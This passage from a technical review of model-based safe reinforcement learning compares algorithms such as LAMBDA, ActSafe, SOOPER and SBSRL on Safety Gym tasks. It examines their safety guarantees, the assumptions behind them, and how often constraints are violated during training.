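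The return of 15 comes from model 4 and the cost of 27 from model 3. They can come from different models because each bound only has to hold for its own quantity. The small number of samples is a bigger problem. In the best case for SWAG, the real system behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. Then, for a fixed policy, the real system and each of the five models are equally likely to have the highest cost, so the real cost exceeds all five predictions with probability 1/6. Reducing that to 5 percent would take 19 models, and later work by the group derives a bound on how many are enough.

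### Results on Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for testing reinforcement learning under safety constraints. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the tasks and the standard protocol. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box in an arena with obstacles, and the layout changes at random in every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's total cost, and the budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

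Yarden As and colleagues used SG6, a set of six tasks that covers every robot and every type of task. Four use Point, a simple robot that turns and drives: PointGoal1, PointGoal2 (with more obstacles), PointButton1 and PointPush1. CarGoal1 uses a robot with two driven wheels, and DoggoGoal1 uses a four-legged robot that must also learn to walk.

The baselines were three model-free algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable cost penalty to standard methods, and CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) computes a new penalty at each update. Ray and colleagues had trained them for 10 million steps per task, or 100 million with the four-legged robot. On SG6, the two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget but earned only 38 and 57 percent of the reward of unconstrained PPO. CPO matched PPO's reward but far exceeded the budget. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian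 methods earned almost no reward.

LAMBDA trained for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task, with five random seeds. It was the only method whose final policy met the constraint in all six tasks, and it learned to walk with the four-legged robot from images alone. The baselines had easier input, because their sensor readings directly indicated where the obstacles were. However, the main comparison stops every method after the same 1 or 2 million steps, when the model-free methods are far from finished, so it is mostly evidence that LAMBDA learns faster. The baselines might have met the constraint later. Yarden As and colleagues also show the levels that the baselines reach after their full 10 or 100 million steps, and they report that LAMBDA needs five to ten times fewer samples.

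LAMBDA's policy on PointPush1 was safe, but it did not learn the task. The robot has to push a box that fills its camera's view, so it cannot see where it is going. To check this explanation, As and colleagues made the box transparent, and LAMBDA then learned the task.

### Which parts matter

The first ablation removed the constraint. On several tasks this version earned about as much reward as the full algorithm, so the constraint reduced reward little there. In the second, As and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the trained policy with short-horizon planning, which samples action sequences and rejects those with too high a predicted cost. This version did considerably worse. They attribute this to the missing critics, without which the planner doesn't account for anything beyond the end of its short plan.

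Neither of these tests the use of uncertainty, so As and colleagues also compared the two bounds with plain averages over the sampled models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) provides an outside check. Its algorithm, Safe SLAC, also learns a latent model from images and uses a multiplier, but it has no sampled models or bounds. Hogewind and colleagues ran it on SG6 with the same budget of 25 and three seeds, and compared its scores with those published for LAMBDA.

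Safe SLAC was competitive with LAMBDA. It earned more reward in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and failed in PointPush1 too. In PointGoal2 it was slightly behind after 1 million steps and ahead after 2 million, whereas LAMBDA's reward had levelled off before 1 million. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to LAMBDA's pessimism. A policy that has to satisfy the worst of five predictions usually stays below the real cost budget, and could have earned more reward by using the rest. Safe SLAC was also faster, taking 10 hours and 14 minutes for a million steps of PointGoal1, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

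On the other hand, Safe SLAC slightly exceeded the budget with the four-legged robot until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's learning rate for that task. Its critic's cost estimates were also too biased to use for setting the multiplier, so they used the real costs of the training episodes instead. A margin like the one LAMBDA's pessimism provides is useful against such errors. Still, Safe SLAC has no measure of epistemic uncertainty and came close to LAMBDA on LAMBDA's own benchmark, so it is hard to attribute most of LAMBDA's success to its bounds.

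### A stricter budget: SafeDreamer

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, training for 2 million steps with five runs per task. They ran LAMBDA from its official code but cut its cost budget from 25 to 2. Their own algorithm earned similar rewards at 94.3 percent lower cost. A robot in these tasks starts clear of all obstacles and could achieve zero cost by standing still, so an impossible budget does not explain why LAMBDA's cost failed to get near zero.

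The comparison provides less evidence about optimism and pessimism, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a more robust world-model method than the 2019 version LAMBDA uses. Huang and colleagues see that older design as a main weakness. When they removed image reconstruction from SafeDreamer's training, its cost no longer fell, which suggests that low cost depends heavily on how accurately the world model represents obstacles. Their robots also had a rear camera, not just a front one, and SafeDreamer learned to push the box. This is consistent with the view that limited visibility had been the problem in PointPush1.

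### Unsafe while learning

All these scores are for finished policies. To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost of all training steps divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, training episodes meet the budget on average if the rate is at most 0.025. Although LAMBDA's final policies were safe, its cost rate was similar to the baselines' and above 0.025 in five of the six tasks.

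Faster learning does not automatically reduce total cost, because equal cost rates over the same number of steps add up to the same total. LAMBDA causes less harm in total only if its user can stop training early while a baseline has to train for much longer to get a comparable policy. Ray and colleagues warn that cost rates from runs of very different lengths are not perfectly comparable, since a long run can average out a bad start. Even a rate of exactly 0.025 adds up to 25,000 harmful steps in a run of a million.

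LAMBDA's design makes early violations likely. It has no safe seed, and its world model learns which situations are costly only from examples in which the robot incurred a cost. The multiplier also starts close to zero (at one millionth in the configuration that Huang and colleagues ran), so the first policy updates optimize almost entirely for reward. Most importantly, LAMBDA uses the pessimistic estimate only to update the policy and the multiplier. It never checks that $\hat J_c\le d$ before it runs a policy in the real environment, so it will run a policy for an episode even if its own models predict that the policy is unsafe. As and colleagues left open how to build prior knowledge about safety into the world model so that the constraint also holds during learning.

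## Keeping the constraint while learning: ActSafe, 2025

LAMBDA raises its penalty on cost only when its models predict that the policy will exceed the budget, and by then it may already be running that policy. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduced CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning), a follow-up from the same group that tries to keep every update within the budget.

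### CERL: a barrier instead of a penalty

CERL keeps LAMBDA's type of world model and still judges a policy's cost by the worst of several models. The models now come from an ensemble of separately trained networks instead of SWAG. The bigger change is the optimizer, which maximizes

$$B_\eta(\pi)=\hat J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-\hat J_c(\pi)\big),\qquad \nabla B_\eta=\nabla\hat J_r-\frac{\eta}{d-\hat J_c}\,\nabla\hat J_c.$$

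Here $\hat J_c$ is the pessimistic cost and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm drops towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the budget, hence the name log barrier. The fraction in the gradient weights the cost term, as LAMBDA's multiplier does. With $\eta=1$, it equals 0.1 when the predicted cost is 10 below the budget, 1 when it is 1 below, and 10 when it is 0.1 below. The policy is therefore pushed harder to reduce cost before it reaches the budget.

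A single large update could still jump over the barrier. The optimizer, Usmanova and colleagues' LBSGD, adapts its step size to prevent this. It can guarantee that every update stays within the budget if the starting policy is safe, the return and cost change smoothly with the policy, and the gradient estimates are unbiased. As and colleagues concede that these conditions are hard to meet in practice. For instance, gradients from a learned model are biased wherever the model is wrong.

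CERL was tested on three image-based Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, for 5 million steps with five seeds. It was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout training, while LAMBDA and the model-free CPO took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. LAMBDA ended with slightly higher reward on one task.

### Why seeking reward is not enough

CERL improves its policy within the set of policies that its models predict are safe, but does nothing to enlarge that set. For example, if a car had to practise recovering from skids before it could certify a fast line through a bend as safe, it would not practise under CERL, because practice earns no reward.

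H-UCRL's kind of optimism does not solve this. The car's model can predict an excellent lap on the fast line, but the safety constraint forbids any policy that takes it. Among the permitted policies, the one with the highest predicted reward can be one that yields no information about skids. The training objective therefore has to reward exploration itself, separately from lap performance.

### Two phases

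ActSafe provides this reason by ignoring reward at first. In each episode of its first phase, it picks the safe policy that promises to visit the most uncertain states:

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\ \max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal M_n}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

$\mathcal S_n$ is the set of policies that the agent can certify as safe in episode $n$. The inner maximization uses the same optimism as H-UCRL, but applies it to uncertainty instead of reward. SOMBRL also rewards the agent for visiting uncertain states, but adds this bonus to the task's reward. After $n^*$ such episodes, ActSafe enters its second phase and searches the enlarged safe set for the policy with the highest reward.

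The set grows by a rule that compares policies with their neighbours. Let $P_n(\pi')=\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi',\tilde f)$ be the pessimistic cost of a policy $\pi'$ that is already in the set. A new policy $\pi$ joins if, for some such $\pi'$,

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

$D$ bounds how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. With $\Delta_t=\|\pi(s_t)-\pi'(s_t)\|$ for the difference between their actions, it is

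$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma_w},\,1\Big\}\Big].$$

The first term covers the cost of the different action itself. The second covers the cost of the remaining steps, which can change because a different action leads to a different next state, but cannot exceed $TC_{\max}$. $L_c$ and $L_f$ bound how quickly the cost and the dynamics change, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

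Suppose the budget is 25 and a safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 22. A neighbouring policy at distance 5 fails the test, because $22+5=27$ exceeds the budget. The agent then runs the safe policy, or others that pass through similar states, and its error bands shrink. If the safe policy's pessimistic cost falls to 18, the sum is 23 and the neighbour joins the safe set, although the agent has never tried it.

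### The theorem

If the model is calibrated, $P_n(\pi')$ is at least the true cost of $\pi'$, and $P_n(\pi')+D$ is at least the true cost of $\pi$. Every policy that passes the test is therefore safe. The seed policies are safe by assumption, and the same argument carries safety from each episode to the next. From this, As and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, ActSafe satisfies $J_c(\pi_n,f)\le d$ in every episode.

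The second half of the theorem concerns reward. Let $\mathcal R_H^\epsilon$ be the policies that an agent could reach from the seed in $H$ rounds of expansion if it knew the true costs and kept a margin of $\epsilon$ below the budget. After $n^*$ episodes of exploration, ActSafe can find a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best in this set, where $n^*$ is the smallest number with

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4}\ \ge\ \text{const}\cdot\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}.$$

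As and colleagues believe this was the first result to combine safety in every episode with a finite bound on learning time for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. The theorem makes four kinds of assumptions:

- The agent starts with a safe seed.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and equally strong everywhere.
- The dynamics have bounded complexity under a known kernel, as in the calibration theorem for Gaussian processes. They and the cost also change at a bounded rate.
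- The agent knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn only the dynamics.

The factor $T^6$ arises because the error in a policy's predicted return can grow like $T^3$, and halving an error takes about four times as much data. For episodes of 1,000 steps, $T^6$ is $10^{18}$. The factor is this large partly because $\epsilon$ measures the error over a whole episode. If the tolerated error per step is fixed instead, $\epsilon$ grows with $T$ and the factor drops to $T^4$, which is still a trillion. ActSafe's bound improves on H-UCRL's, which was exponential in $T$, but it is still too large to use for planning a training run.

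Each round of expansion is also tiny. With $T=1{,}000$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the second term of $D$ alone is a million times the average of $L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w$, so for a neighbour at distance 5 that average can be at most five millionths. Reaching a substantially different policy from a cautious seed could therefore take an enormous $H$. Some good policies may be out of reach for any $H$, because every path to them passes through unsafe ones.

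### From the proof to a working algorithm

Nobody can search $\mathcal S_n$ directly when policies are neural networks, so the practical version tests each policy on its own:

$$\widehat{\mathcal S}_n=\Big\{\pi:\ \max_{\tilde f}\,J_c(\pi,\tilde f)\le d\Big\},$$

where $\tilde f$ ranges over the models inside the current error bands. As and colleagues justify the switch by stating that $\widehat{\mathcal S}_n$ is a subset of $\mathcal S_n$. This does not seem to follow from the definitions, since a policy can pass the new test without having a certified neighbour. Safety doesn't depend on it, though: if the true dynamics lie inside the bands, any policy that passes is safe. A more practical difference is that the new test can reject the seed itself while the model is still vague.

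For camera images, ActSafe uses a policy with 750,000 parameters and an ensemble of the recurrent world models that LAMBDA introduced to this line of work. The disagreement between the models serves as $\sigma_n$. The algorithm adds $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ to the cost of every simulated step instead of searching for the worst model. This gives a valid pessimistic estimate if $\lambda$ is large enough, but As and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by hand. The policy updates use CERL's optimizer, LBSGD.

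An untrained network cannot tell which actions are safe, so the image-based experiments begin with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which the agent collects data and safety is not required. The warm-up is 4 percent of the training run, and As and colleagues compare it to data collection under supervision. But it lasts 200 episodes, and even an agent that exactly met the budget of 25 harmful contacts per episode would make 5,000 of them.

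### What ActSafe achieved

The experiments with Gaussian processes are closest to the theory, though the planner still approximates the worst case by taking the highest cost among a set of randomly simulated trajectories. A pendulum had to stay below a speed limit with a cost budget of zero, and a cart with a pole had to stay near the centre of its track. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used the learned model to plan the swing-up. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning. A version that planned with the mean model violated the constraints, and so did OpAx, an earlier algorithm from the same group, which seeks uncertainty without regard to safety. Both earned more reward than ActSafe, which had to keep some distance from the limits.

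On the image-based Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot, As and colleagues gave every method the same warm-up and ran ten seeds. ActSafe incurred much lower costs than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. It also stayed safe with the four-legged robot, but earned moderately less reward than LAMBDA. A variant of SafeDreamer did worse than both on the Point tasks. Huang and colleagues had found that SafeDreamer did better than LAMBDA, but they used a cost budget of 2 instead of 25.

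Experiments suggest that this safety depends on both the optimizer, LBSGD, and pessimism. When As and colleagues replaced LBSGD with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, ActSafe exceeded the budget during learning, despite the warm-up. They also tested transfer from a simulator by training the agent for 300,000 steps in one version of a navigation task, then moving it to another with different motor gearing and friction. Without LBSGD and pessimism, the transfer was not always safe.

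The sparse-reward tasks test the exploration phase. Three are Safety Gym tasks that As and colleagues changed so that the robot gets little or no guidance towards its target. In the button task, for example, it earns a reward only when it is right next to the button. ActSafe did far better than a greedy version in all three and violated the constraint once. On a cart-pole task with a sparse reward and a penalty on large actions, random exploration and greedy planning achieved almost nothing. An agent with an uncertainty bonus learned something, and ActSafe did best.

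OpAx failed on the same cart-pole task after a million steps of exploration but solved it after 1.25 million. The ActSafe paper attributes the delay to OpAx also exploring unsafe states, where there was no reward to find. A constraint can speed up learning by ruling out regions with no reward.

These results are good evidence that seeking uncertainty helps when rewards are sparse, as H-UCRL's experiments had already suggested. They are weaker evidence for the argument about enlarging the safe set, because a greedy agent can fail on these tasks by never finding the reward. A better test of that argument would use dense rewards and place the best policy outside the initial safe set.

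### Exploring without giving up reward: SOOPER

During its first phase, ActSafe can perform arbitrarily badly at the task. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that this phase wastes effort on a policy unrelated to the task, and that ActSafe's theorem guarantees nothing about reward until the phase ends. A model learned without a reward can serve several tasks afterwards, but the phase is unsuitable for a machine that has to work while it learns.

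Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a safe but mediocre policy $\hat\pi$, which could come from a simulator or from old data. The agent follows its own ambitious policy and checks every action before taking it. It goes ahead only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

and otherwise lets $\hat\pi$ choose. Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost of the episode so far, and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ and following $\hat\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. Leaving the discount aside, suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used up 10. If the action and the retreat after it would cost at most 12, the agent may proceed. Had it already used up 14, the total would be 26 and $\hat\pi$ would take over.

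The agent trains in a simulation that ends whenever $\hat\pi$ would take over, and its final reward is a cautious estimate of what $\hat\pi$ would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely do better. The simulation has no separate constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning method can be used. A bonus for uncertainty encourages the agent both to search for reward and to enlarge the safe set. Wendl and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every episode with high probability, and that cumulative regret is at most of order $\Gamma_N^{7/2}\log(N)\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma_N$ measures the information the agent can gain. ActSafe's theorem bounds only the shortfall of the final policy.

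In exchange, SOOPER makes a stronger assumption about the starting policy. ActSafe's seed has to be safe from the usual starting state, whereas SOOPER's $\hat\pi$ must have an expected future cost no higher than that of the best safe policy from every state, including any bad state the agent has reached.

SOOPER met the constraint throughout training on five simulated tasks where the starting policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. Wendl and colleagues did not include ActSafe among their baselines, so these tests don't measure how much ActSafe loses by having a reward-free phase. They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and stayed within the constraint throughout.

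### How many models are enough? SBSRL

ActSafe's proof relies on the worst of all plausible models, while its implementation uses a few samples or a hand-tuned penalty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such shortcuts give up the guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, builds the sampling into the theorem. It draws $M$ complete models from a Gaussian process before learning starts and requires

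$$J_c(\pi,\tilde f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

With enough samples, at least one probably lies within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The safety margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference. As data come in, the algorithm clips all the samples to the current error bands.

To see how many samples this takes, consider one coordinate of the state. The probability that a random function comes within $\zeta$ of the truth is at least $e^{-(B^2/2+\phi)}$. $B$ bounds the complexity of the unknown part of the dynamics, and $\phi$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. All $p$ coordinates have to match at once, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all $M$ samples miss is at most $\delta$ if

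$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-p\,(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\phi=2$, this gives about 35 samples for one state dimension, 66,000 for four and 120 million for the model car's seven. Even $\phi=2$ is generous for long episodes, because the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ grows with $T^2$. With a single dimension, 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, a margin of 10 requires $\zeta$ to be about one millionth.

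Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and use 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five networks in their ensembles. They state that the theorem does not carry over to the ensemble version. SBSRL shows what a sampling-based guarantee would require, but its practical version also has no guarantee.

SBSRL also explores differently. It maximizes reward under the mean model, but requires the expected total uncertainty along the trajectory to exceed a threshold. The agent keeps the greedy policy if it meets this requirement and otherwise has to pick a more informative safe policy. Once no safe policy reaches the threshold, the model is accurate enough on the whole safe set and exploration ends.

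On the pendulum swing-up, Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before pursuing reward. SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner and stayed safe. In SBSRL's first episode, the exploration condition made little difference because the greedy policy was already informative. These results support the objection to a reward-free phase, though only on a small task. The condition's threshold also needs tuning, because if it is too high, no policy can meet it and exploration stops early. On the real car, SBSRL started from 25,000 recorded transitions and improved on its starting policy over 75 episodes without exceeding the budget. A version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs.

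All these algorithms need someone to return the machine to a starting state after each episode. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the resets but requires repeated planning during operation. Each plan took about 32 milliseconds in a car-racing task.
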